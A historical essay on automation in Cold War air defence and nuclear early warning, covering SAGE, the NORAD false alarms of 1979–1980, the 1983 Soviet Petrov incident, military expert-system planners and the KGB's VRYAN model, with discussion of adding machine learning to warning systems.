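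US policy in the mid-1950s also treated air defence and retaliation differently. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that Air Defense Command forces could fire immediately on intruding aircraft if the command had positively identified them as hostile. American bombers would meanwhile fly to their launching points, but would go no further without an order that only the president could give. Computers could therefore help direct the air battle within minutes, while the decision to launch a nuclear strike remained outside the feedback loop.

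### The dates and cost of SAGE

Sources give dates from 1961 to 1963 for the completion of SAGE. MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates its full deployment to 1963, while MITRE's *The SAGE Story* gives both 1962 and 1963. Wainstein and colleagues, who worked from official records, date the completion of the basic system to December 1961, when the Sioux City direction centre opened. An Air Force history, Winkler's *Searching the Skies* (1997), also gives 1961. The later dates may reflect additions to the basic system.

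Sources disagree less about when SAGE ended. GCN's *Biggest Iron* (2007) says the Air Force was about to shut it down in December 1982, and Winkler records that four new control centres replaced the last six SAGE centres during 1983. SAGE therefore served for about 25 years from June 1958, when the New York sector became operational. It was at full size for only a small part of that time, since the number of centres fell from about two dozen in 1962 to six in 1969. By the end, the computers had aged badly, and the Air Force often had to buy replacement vacuum tubes from Eastern-bloc countries. The new centres' computers, each the size of a vending machine, could do more than the old ones, which had filled half an acre.

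SAGE's final cost is harder to establish. Wainstein and colleagues report that the initial plan was for 46 direction centres at $1.128 billion. MIT Lincoln Laboratory states that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, but gives no total. MITRE repeats the claim in the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation. If the claim is right, the Air Force paid more than it had expected and got about half the planned centres.

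### Design space

Engineers can only prepare a controller for conditions they have thought of. Hagström calls these conditions the system's "design space", meaning the mathematical model of how the system relates to its surroundings. An autopilot's model, for example, covers the forces of the air, the engine and gravity. Designers can predict what the system will do only within the design space, because the system has no description of conditions outside it.

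The Phalanx crew takes precautions because the gun's model does not account for a friendly helicopter that looks like a target. The crew must keep such things away so that the surroundings match the model.

That is much harder to do with the whole sky, as the builders of early radars discovered. An experimental radar in Maine picked up echoes that looked like storms but came from the northern lights. Wainstein and colleagues report a 1958 test of the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of Arctic radars, in which bombers and tanker aircraft made 73 flights through the line. The main radars detected every flight, but their automatic alarm went off about 9,750 times, and only 14 per cent of the alarms were genuine. Suspected causes of the false alarms included clouds, ice and electronic interference. A second type of radar produced up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence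 in it. In October 1960 a new missile-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which at first looked like a possible missile threat. The system had not predicted any points of impact, and the commands treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering to stop the Moon from causing another alarm.

SAGE's equipment worked, but the system was designed to counter bombers and soon faced a threat from missiles as well. In October 1957, eight months before the first SAGE sector opened, the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, which showed that intercontinental missiles were on their way. SAGE could not stop missiles, and a handful of them could have wrecked its conspicuous blockhouses. The Air Force planned hardened centres but cancelled them in March 1960 after the Department of Defense objected to the cost.

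An enemy can also deliberately push a system outside the conditions it was designed for. A raid with more bombers than SAGE could handle would have been a simple way to do this. Hagström points out that commanders need weapons that behave predictably, but an opponent may use that predictability to deceive them.

### Why feedback control won acceptance

Militaries accepted these systems partly for their speed, but speed cannot be the only reason. A president considering launch on warning would also have little time, yet the United States has kept that decision with a human.

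Being able to measure the error in these systems also mattered. The error might be how many degrees a gun is off target, or how many kilometres an interceptor is from the bomber it is chasing. Each new measurement shows whether the last correction helped, and an observer can usually tell afterwards whether the system succeeded.

The physics is well understood too. Equations describe how a rocket accelerates and how a bullet falls, so engineers can calculate a safe gain before they build anything. Hagström notes that for problems of this kind, such as calculating the forces on an aircraft, explicit equations have proved more useful than machine learning.

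Finally, engineers could repeat their trials until the systems worked. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a small version of SAGE around Cape Cod and tested it with aircraft two afternoons a week from October 1953 to June 1954. In a later series of eight tests, 50 aircraft made mock attacks on Boston. The defenders sent up 62 interceptors, of which 24 succeeded. By 1957, after several more rounds of testing, the success rate was close to 100 per cent, as long as the raid did not require more interceptions than the system could direct at once. The engineers also combined recorded flights and radar clutter into simulated raids. Outsiders doubted these simulations at first but eventually accepted them as a valid part of testing and training.

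Despite good test results, the Army, which ran the anti-aircraft guns and missiles around military and industrial areas, at first refused to put them under SAGE. Interceptor crews were convinced that the gunners shot at anything in the air. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE control of all air-defence weapons but let the Army relay the commands through its own system. The dispute was mostly about which service would be in charge, and much less about whether a computer could guide an interception.

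### Judging an enemy's intent

Working out whether an enemy means to attack is a different kind of problem, because no instrument measures intent. SAGE's radars could measure an aircraft's position and speed, and the prototype also received flight plans and signals that identified friendly aircraft. These data could show that an aircraft was unknown, but not what its crew planned to do.

Once a radar has tracked a missile for long enough, a computer can use physics to predict roughly where it will land, but no equation predicts why a government fired it or whether more will follow. Another chapter of Boulanin's collection, on the engineering of autonomous systems, uses the example of a ball on a residential street to show how much a small detail can matter. The ball takes up very little of a driver's view, but it means a child may run out after it.

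The same chapter observes that other actors with goals of their own can change how a system's whole environment behaves. In a stock-market "flash crash", trading programs respond to each other's sales by selling more, and two rival states might react to each other's military alerts in a similar way. An enemy who knows which signs a warning system relies on can also hide or fake them, whereas the air does not try to fool an autopilot.

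No one can run realistic trials either. In the SAGE tests, US Air Force bombers flew simulated attacks on Boston, and everyone involved knew the attacks weren't real. The tests therefore showed whether SAGE could find bombers and guide fighters to them, but not whether officers would recognise a real attack or realise that an unexplained group of aircraft was harmless.

Feedback also depends on having another chance to correct an error. The gun with fresh measurements overshot by 2 degrees and was almost on target one step later, but a leader who launches nuclear missiles because of a mistaken warning cannot correct the error afterwards.

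People can't measure intent either but, like the doctors who used MYCIN, they can draw on knowledge that nobody put into the machine. When the Moon caused a false alarm, for instance, an officer could have asked whether relations with Moscow were bad enough for an attack to make sense.

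## How early-warning systems turn sensor readings into an alarm

In 1980, after a series of false alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), is an unusually clear official account of how a sensor reading leads to an alarm. Newer satellites and computers have since replaced much of the equipment, but the steps still follow much the same order.

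### From heat to a predicted target

The first sign of an attack would be heat from the missiles' engines. American warning satellites of the time spun about six times a minute, so their telescopes passed over any one place about every ten seconds and would have detected a missile with a four-minute burn about 24 times. Software screened out faint sources and compared the rest with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet launches. People chose the thresholds and stored signatures in advance, but nobody made a decision as each reading arrived.

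Other heat sources can resemble a missile or blind the sensor. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, recounts that a burning gas pipeline dazzled an American satellite over Siberia in 1975. The military readily assumed instead that the Soviet Union had used a secret anti-satellite weapon. Hart and Goldwater call the choice of sensitivity a continuing problem.

A series of sightings gives a missile's track. While the engines are still burning, their cutoff time is unknown, so the computer can predict only a range of possible impact points, called a fan. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The exercise was not unusual, but the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as the White House military aide William Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile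 Warning* (1980). The warning centres convened an emergency conference.

Radar can narrow the prediction because it tracks the missile itself, and gravity determines nearly all of the missile's path once the engines have stopped. But a radar track does not show what a falling object is. In October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body about to drop out of orbit. It would have satisfied the invented Radar rule in the earlier example, which infers an attack from any object falling towards home territory.

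### Where officers take over

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected and analysed the data from all the sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to the other three posts. Officers there could therefore compare NORAD's figures for a submarine attack with a separate calculation made from the sensor data. The older radars that would detect intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD.

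Officers then decided what the data meant, in up to three stages. Duty officers at the four posts first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect the forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

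Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. All of these followed a real physical detection or a change to the sensors. The warning centres held another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to examine detections that might have threatened North America, rising from about one every five days to one every two or three days. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in those 18 months. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment also sent false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

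Officers did not always follow their procedures. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference that included the Secretary of Defense during the October 1979 alarm. The staff considered it but held only a threat assessment conference. The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had less room for judgement. The instructions were to send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft on any indication of an attack, so the officer was in effect carrying out an if-then rule.

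### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Press reports said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still often describe the incident that way, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls this a distortion.

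According to the National Security Archive's later summary of the documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the checks that followed in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

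Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference took less than six minutes to judge the attack false. The chronology entry *November 9, 1979* says the test data appeared for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare there was no attack. The six- and eight-minute figures may measure different intervals. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

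Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Schaefer writes that all the land-based missile bases went on a low-level alert, in which crews take the launch keys out of their safes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown had better access to the facts than Schaefer, a magazine writer, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

Brown also wrote that new rules on connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. Four months later, two more such incidents occurred within two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position, which sent out test data as real. Nobody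 reacted to the 6 March data, because NORAD had warned everyone involved 72 hours before the test and had an open voice line to them during it. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the cost at $16 million.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 began in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts and did not analyse sensor data itself. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

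At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the false data appeared, the duty officer nevertheless sent the crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. Six minutes after the alarm began, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. Brown reported these later figures to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

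Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered further procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

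The alert ended after 33 minutes, slightly longer than a Soviet missile would have needed to reach the United States.

In a famous story about the November 1979 alarm, Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, said that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then 2,200. The hour and the numbers fit the June 1980 alarm better, so Gates may have confused the two.

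On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. A program installed to catch the error failed to stop it. The Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the equipment was unreliable, and stayed on alert for 17 minutes. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day as well, but Brown and the senators mention only a display conference, and GAO is probably mistaken.

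The chip may not explain all the false totals. Most contained only twos and zeros, but Brown also recorded displays of 9,000 missiles during a six-second alarm on 28 May and 6 missiles on 6 June. He later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

NORAD's staff could not see the fault because their own display received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and they had no way to see the messages they were sending to others. NORAD therefore added a display of outgoing messages and removed the space for the number of missiles from the line-check message. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short number from each message and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the number has 16 binary digits, the check misses random damage in transit about once in 65,000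 times. The check cannot detect an error if a chip alters the message before the sender calculates the number, because the number will then match the false message. To catch such errors, NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.

The Strategic Air Command also changed its rule to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

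GAO reported in 1985 that false events were continuing despite these measures and that the computers at NORAD and the other commands did not process data identically. It testified that year that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Senators Hart and Goldwater had rejected the idea that the country had been close to nuclear war. They have the better case on that point, since starting an aircraft's engines is easy to reverse and nobody had asked the president for a decision. But the alarms came in ordinary times, and Brown considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

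### How much a second sensor helps

Dual phenomenology works well if the satellites and radars fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites raise ten false alarms a year and radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of them. That gives one confirmed false alarm every 100 years. Now suppose that one false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that affects both channels, such as test data fed into the computer that combines them. Radar will appear to confirm all of these. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 years, assuming one real attack that both sensors detect.

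| Over 1,000 years | No common faults | One false alarm in 100 has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite alarms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Confirmed by chance | 10 | 9.9 |
| Confirmed because of a common fault | 0 | 100 |
| Real attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a confirmed alarm is real | 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 1 in 111 (about 0.9%) |

Faults common to both channels shorten the average interval between confirmed false alarms from 100 years to about nine. A better radar that wrongly confirmed only one alarm in 10,000 would lengthen the interval to just under ten years, because these faults cause nearly all the confirmed false alarms. The engineers would do better to look for equipment, software and data that both channels share.

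Both of NORAD's failures were of this kind, because the false data entered after the system had combined the satellite and radar reports. Officers discovered the mistake by checking sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The second sensor protected them only because they could see its data by a separate route.

The results also depend on how likely an attack is. If a crisis raised the expected rate of attack to one in ten years, and the equipment behaved as before, a confirmed alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time without common faults and 48 per cent with them. An officer would therefore be right to take a confirmed alarm more seriously during a crisis, though it could still easily be false.

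Requiring confirmation also makes a system more likely to miss a real attack. If each of two sensors misses one real attack in 100, independently of the other, a system that needs both will miss about two in 100.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The account of the Soviet alarm rests largely on what participants said years later, and nothing equivalent to the Senate report or Brown's memos has been published. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a tense time, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) reports that the system had gone into service in late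 1982, before it was fully ready.

The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual, but they would not have picked up real missiles until minutes after the satellites did. By most accounts he decided in about five minutes, before radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

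The usual explanation of the fault is sunlight. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, the satellite and some high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The Soviet Union later added satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which viewed the same area from another direction, so one reflection was less likely to cause false readings from both groups. Even so, Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but not reliably a single launch. Russia has since replaced those satellites. *Early warning* estimates that four of the new ones may have been working in January 2026, which is enough for continuous coverage, but that reliable detection would probably take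 ten.

If Petrov had reported the attack as real, the political leadership would have been more likely to act on the warning, but nobody can say by how much. He did not control any missiles, and officers above him would have had to believe the warning and persuade the leadership to act. The claim, common in popular accounts, that he prevented a nuclear war is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

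His main argument was also less reliable than its success suggests. It worked because this fault happened to show only a few missiles. A false alarm showing 1,400 missiles, like the one that test data caused at NORAD in 1979, would have looked much more like the barrage he expected. The lack of radar confirmation and his doubts about the satellites would have applied to an alarm of any size.

### Showing the evidence or only the conclusion

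The Soviet satellite had measured a flash of infrared light. In later interviews, Petrov said that a red screen displayed the word "launch", that the computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest", and that the wording changed to "missile attack" after the system reported further launches. The system had inferred a launch from the flash, but the screen displayed it as an observation.

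The change of wording shows that the system counted the five reports as five pieces of evidence. If reflected sunlight caused them all, it should have counted them as one. MYCIN's formula makes the same error when several rules rely on the same false signal.

A more useful display would have shown how bright the source was and how long it lasted, whether the sun was close to the satellite's line of sight, and when radar could first confirm a missile. An officer who, unlike Petrov, had not worked on the software could then have asked the right questions. Showing only the conclusion also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

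The American command posts did better in this respect. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers could see from the start that no sensor supported the false totals. But the number on the screen was still misleading, since nothing distinguished a count of missiles from a corrupted line check. Hart and Goldwater's account suggests that a good display is not enough. Officers at the Strategic Air Command had the sensor readings and a denial from NORAD, but still sent the crews to their aircraft because their instructions required it.

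One argument for simple displays is that an officer with only a few minutes cannot study raw readings from several satellites and a chain of radars, and a crowded screen could hide a real attack. A reasonable compromise is to show the conclusion first and keep the supporting measurements visible, along with any sensor that should have detected something but has not.

### Adding machine learning

American officials have described the general direction of their plans but not the details. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising nuclear command and control, and that people would keep the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues infer from this and similar statements that the military will use AI to combine data from different sensors, partly to reduce false positives.

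In one publicly known project, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a system to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. She adds that AI could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty instrument.

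Engineers have plenty of data for some of this work. States regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, and the thousands of routine display conferences show how often harmless things resemble a launch. A model that sorts missiles from other objects can therefore learn from real examples, and engineers can test it on recordings it has not seen.

A model that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way would have only simulations to learn from and would also be hard to test. Engineers can count how often it detects a simulated attack, but the result depends on how well the simulation's designers guessed what an enemy would do. The rate of rare false alarms is also hard to measure. If false alarms occur at random, a system must run for about 300 years without one before engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one a century. They can speed up testing by replaying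 old sensor data faster than real time, but this covers only conditions that the sensors have already recorded.

The earlier calculation suggests that recognising faulty equipment or stray test data would be the most helpful of these uses, because it could make confirmed false alarms much rarer. If a learned filter instead removed nine-tenths of the ordinary false alarms from the satellites but left the common faults alone, duty officers would have far fewer alarms to deal with, but confirmed false alarms would still come about once in ten years.

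Combining satellite and radar data in a single model could shorten the process of turning readings into an alarm. But if officers see only the model's output, a mistake in the model affects both channels at once, as the test data did in 1979. The officers would need to see each sensor's readings separately to catch it.

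## Expert systems and computer models as advisers

Planning was a natural next use for expert systems because planners usually have hours or days, rather than the minutes available to officers judging a warning, and someone can reject a bad suggestion before anyone acts on it. From the late 1970s the US military paid for several systems that advised on conventional air operations. Over the same years the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model with the much harder task of warning the leadership when the United States might be tempted to launch a nuclear first strike.

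### Choosing airfields to attack

RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, built the tactical air target recommender (TATR). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, paid for it. TATR helped Air Force planners decide which enemy airfields to attack the next day, what to hit on each one, and which aircraft and bombs to send.

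Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) argue in *TATR* that planners would need such help because few officers would have much experience of this work when a war began. They also mention a general lack of expertise in large-scale modern war, which is a problem for an expert system because it can hold only what its experts know.

The RAND team wrote TATR's rules in a language close to English so that Air Force planners could read and correct them. One rule rated parked aircraft an "excellent" target if more than 25 per cent of them stood in the open, "very good" above 20 per cent and "good" above 15 per cent. Other rules estimated how many sorties, or single flights by one aircraft, an airfield could support. TATR calculated the number that each resource, such as aircraft, munitions, fuel or maintenance, could support and took the smallest. If an airfield had fuel for 100 sorties and munitions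 for 120, destroying a tenth of the munitions would leave enough for 108 and would not reduce the number of sorties.

The program then ranked the airfields by the number of sorties an attack would prevent. In one sample list, 24 aircraft would cut the first airfield's capacity from 640 sorties to 238, while the same number of aircraft, with the same expected losses, would cut another airfield's capacity only from 288 to 270. The planner could change the targets, the weapons or the rules themselves, and run the plan forward several days to see the effects.

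All four airfields in TATR's prototype database had a nuclear capability. A planner could ask for a plan to destroy that capability, but the sample lists ranked airfields only by lost sorties. They did not show that a raid on aircraft and munitions might look to the enemy like an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces, which is one way inadvertent escalation can begin. TATR had a separate file for political limits set by higher authorities, but someone had to think of a limit before the program could apply it.

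Callero and colleagues do not give the total number of rules or report a formal test. Air Force planners tried successive versions, and their reactions led to new rules. The version described in *TATR* (Callero, Jamison and Waterman, 1982) had ranked airfields differently, mainly by how much an attack would reduce a threat index per aircraft sent. Trials of this kind can show that experts find the rules sensible, but not that the resulting plans are better than those the experts would have made unaided.

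In 1982 the team hoped to hand TATR to the Air Force for operational experiments, but it was still a prototype when the project's final report appeared in 1984. It used invented figures for weapons, was not connected to the Air Force's databases, and left out escort fighters and the aircraft needed to suppress air defences.

### Crisis plans and air missions

MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the government, built two planning systems. KBS drew up responses to a crisis, and KNOBS planned individual air missions.

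KBS grew out of a project that began in 1977 to help officers write accurate crisis messages. The developers found that a program could not check a message without a good deal of information about the situation it described, so they turned to planning the whole response. In *KBS*, Benoit, Lemmon and Slander (1982) describe a demonstration limited to air shows of force, in which a state flies combat aircraft near a border to deter a threat. To avoid using secret data, they invented a scenario in which Oregon was threatening California and Texas had offered to send aircraft.

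KBS used three kinds of rule. The first generated options, such as the airbases nearest the threatened area. The second tested whether an option was feasible, for example whether a runway was long enough. The third broke a task into smaller steps. In one sample plan, 13 attack aircraft flew from Texas to Edwards Air Force Base in California, avoiding Nevada and New Mexico, and made 25 flights a day. When the user asked for a different type of aircraft, KBS found another base that could supply it and worked out new routes. When a possible base lacked communications equipment, KBS located a kit in Houston and a transport aircraft to deliver it.

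Like MYCIN, KBS could explain its choices. When it picked one model of the A-10 attack aircraft over another and the user typed WHY, it answered "Next in list of instances". The developers had not written a rule for choosing between models, so KBS took the first one on its list. In a finished plan, that choice would have looked as well founded as the others.

The team took its rules from planners on the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, and compared the program's plans with plans the staff proposed. Benoit and colleagues described the results only in general terms, as showing "substantial promise". They had not yet shown that KBS could work in an operational setting, so they recommended running it alongside existing methods in a military exercise. Operational use would involve much larger databases, for instance, and require rules for many more kinds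 of operation.

*KNOBS* (Engelman, 1979) introduced MITRE's other system, an experimental "consultant" for air missions. KNOBS helped the user assign aircraft and bombs to each target. Courand, O'Reilly and Payne (1984), in *OCA Mission Planning*, recommended combining KNOBS with two other planning aids but expected a newer system, TEMPLAR, to replace it.

TEMPLAR got much closer to regular use. The defence company TRW developed it between 1985 and 1988 to prepare the air tasking order, which lists the missions every unit in a theatre is to fly the next day. It kept a useful feature of KNOBS: the user and the program took turns filling in the same form, and the program could revise its own entries but not the user's.

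Siska, Press and Lipinski report in *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)* that the finished program had almost 350,000 lines of code. The Air Force installed it at three sites, including the South Carolina headquarters of an operational command, the Ninth Air Force. The developers call the project a success, but installing a system at a headquarters does not show that officers would have relied on it in a war.

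Much of the work they describe had little to do with AI. The Ninth Air Force had planned almost entirely by hand, with two spreadsheets for counting flights and tanker aircraft, and had not written down many of its methods. The team had to build and check ordinary planning software before it could decide what the rules should be.

### The Strategic Computing programme

DARPA also sponsored TEMPLAR, but its largest investment in military AI was the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The programme paid for faster chips, parallel computers and research on vision, speech and expert systems. It aimed to demonstrate their usefulness in a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to advise naval commanders in battle.

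DARPA also wanted a general expert-system tool that any service could fill with its own rules, much as the Stanford group had reused MYCIN's inference engine in EMYCIN. It funded two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop one. Both produced software, but not the general tool DARPA wanted. By the early 1990s the agency had moved its emphasis from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

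The MITRE and TRW projects suggest why a general tool would have helped less than DARPA expected. Benoit and colleagues wrote that their design could handle any planning problem if someone replaced the rules. But most of the work was writing the rules and connecting the program to real data, which a general tool would not do.

### Planning again after an attack

These prototypes all planned conventional operations, but nuclear planners have a similar problem and less time to solve it. A nuclear war plan matches weapons to targets in advance. If an enemy strikes first, many of those weapons will be destroyed, and those that survive may not be the ones assigned to the most important targets.

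Suppose a state has 100 missiles, each assigned to a different target, and 20 of the targets are essential to its plan. An attack destroys 75 missiles at random. On average, 15 of the 20 essential targets no longer have a missile assigned to them, even though the 25 surviving missiles could cover all 20. The state could assign two missiles to each essential target beforehand, but each of those targets would still have about a 56 per cent chance of losing both. Reassigning the surviving missiles solves the problem if someone can do it quickly and the missiles can accept new targets.

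The proportions are plausible. In 1990, American analysts estimated that a surprise attack in the early 1980s would have left the Soviet Union able to deliver about 1,500 of the 6,100 warheads its wartime objectives required.

A computer can match 25 missiles to 20 targets almost instantly, even with limits on range and timing. Finding out which missiles have survived is much harder, because the attack may have destroyed the sensors and communications that would report this. When reports were missing, TATR assumed that every planned strike had taken place and caused the expected damage. A planner who learned otherwise could correct the record the next day, but a nuclear commander might never receive the correction. If the program assigned a destroyed missile to an essential target, the new plan would look complete but leave that target uncovered.

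American procedures let a president ask for a new plan if time allows, so the military must have some way to produce one. Most details of the software are classified. The case for automating this work is strongest once a leader has decided to retaliate, because the program then only has to match weapons to targets. The case is weaker if fast replanning encourages leaders to think they can fight a nuclear war in controlled stages.

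### A score for the balance of power

The KGB's model, by contrast, was in regular use and dealt directly with nuclear war. Most of what is public about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board drew on defectors and other secret sources, and the US government removed many passages before releasing the review in 2015.

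The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The agency told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that relations with the United States had become too complicated to assess without such a model. The model's name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Its database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret economic statistics.

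The program reduced all this to a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. KGB analysts had expected the score to improve as Soviet technology advanced, but it fell.

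The score could fall without any hostile act. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet economy and armed forces grew by 2 per cent a year and America's by 5 per cent. The score would drop from 60 to 45 in about ten years, even if nobody in Washington had considered attacking. The KGB's analysts read the decline as a warning because they assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The model was built on that assumption, so its results could not test it.

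The Board describes the model's purpose in two ways. According to the main text, it was meant to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first, which would be a reason for vigilance. According to the summary, it would warn when a Soviet pre-emptive attack might be justified, which could be a reason to start a war. According to one sentence, the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but the censors removed the words showing who had claimed this. The Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results.

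How much the score influenced Soviet leaders is therefore uncertain. The Board suspected that the score appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers and the model seemed to turn a confusing question into a measurement. According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate, the results may themselves have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

### Officers who reported what Moscow expected

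VRYAN, often shortened to RYAN, also became the name of a huge intelligence-gathering effort. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He had a special unit draw up instructions for KGB stations abroad by November. The unit's staff asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers in the field reportedly thought the resulting requirements were poorly conceived.

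Some requirements were sensible, such as learning about NATO's war plans and the activities of the National Security Council, which advises the American president. Others were much harder to interpret. Officers had to watch for movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because wealthy people who knew a war was coming would move their valuables.

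In February 1983 the KGB ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on VRYAN in London believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarming reports about Western military preparations to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain in 1985, said these reports had reinforced fears in Moscow.

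Unlike the sensor that measured a gun's direction, the KGB's stations were influenced by what headquarters feared. Headquarters asked for signs of an attack, officers supplied them, and headquarters took the reports as a reason to ask for more. People at the stations could have corrected the error, but the reporting system rewarded them for adding to it.

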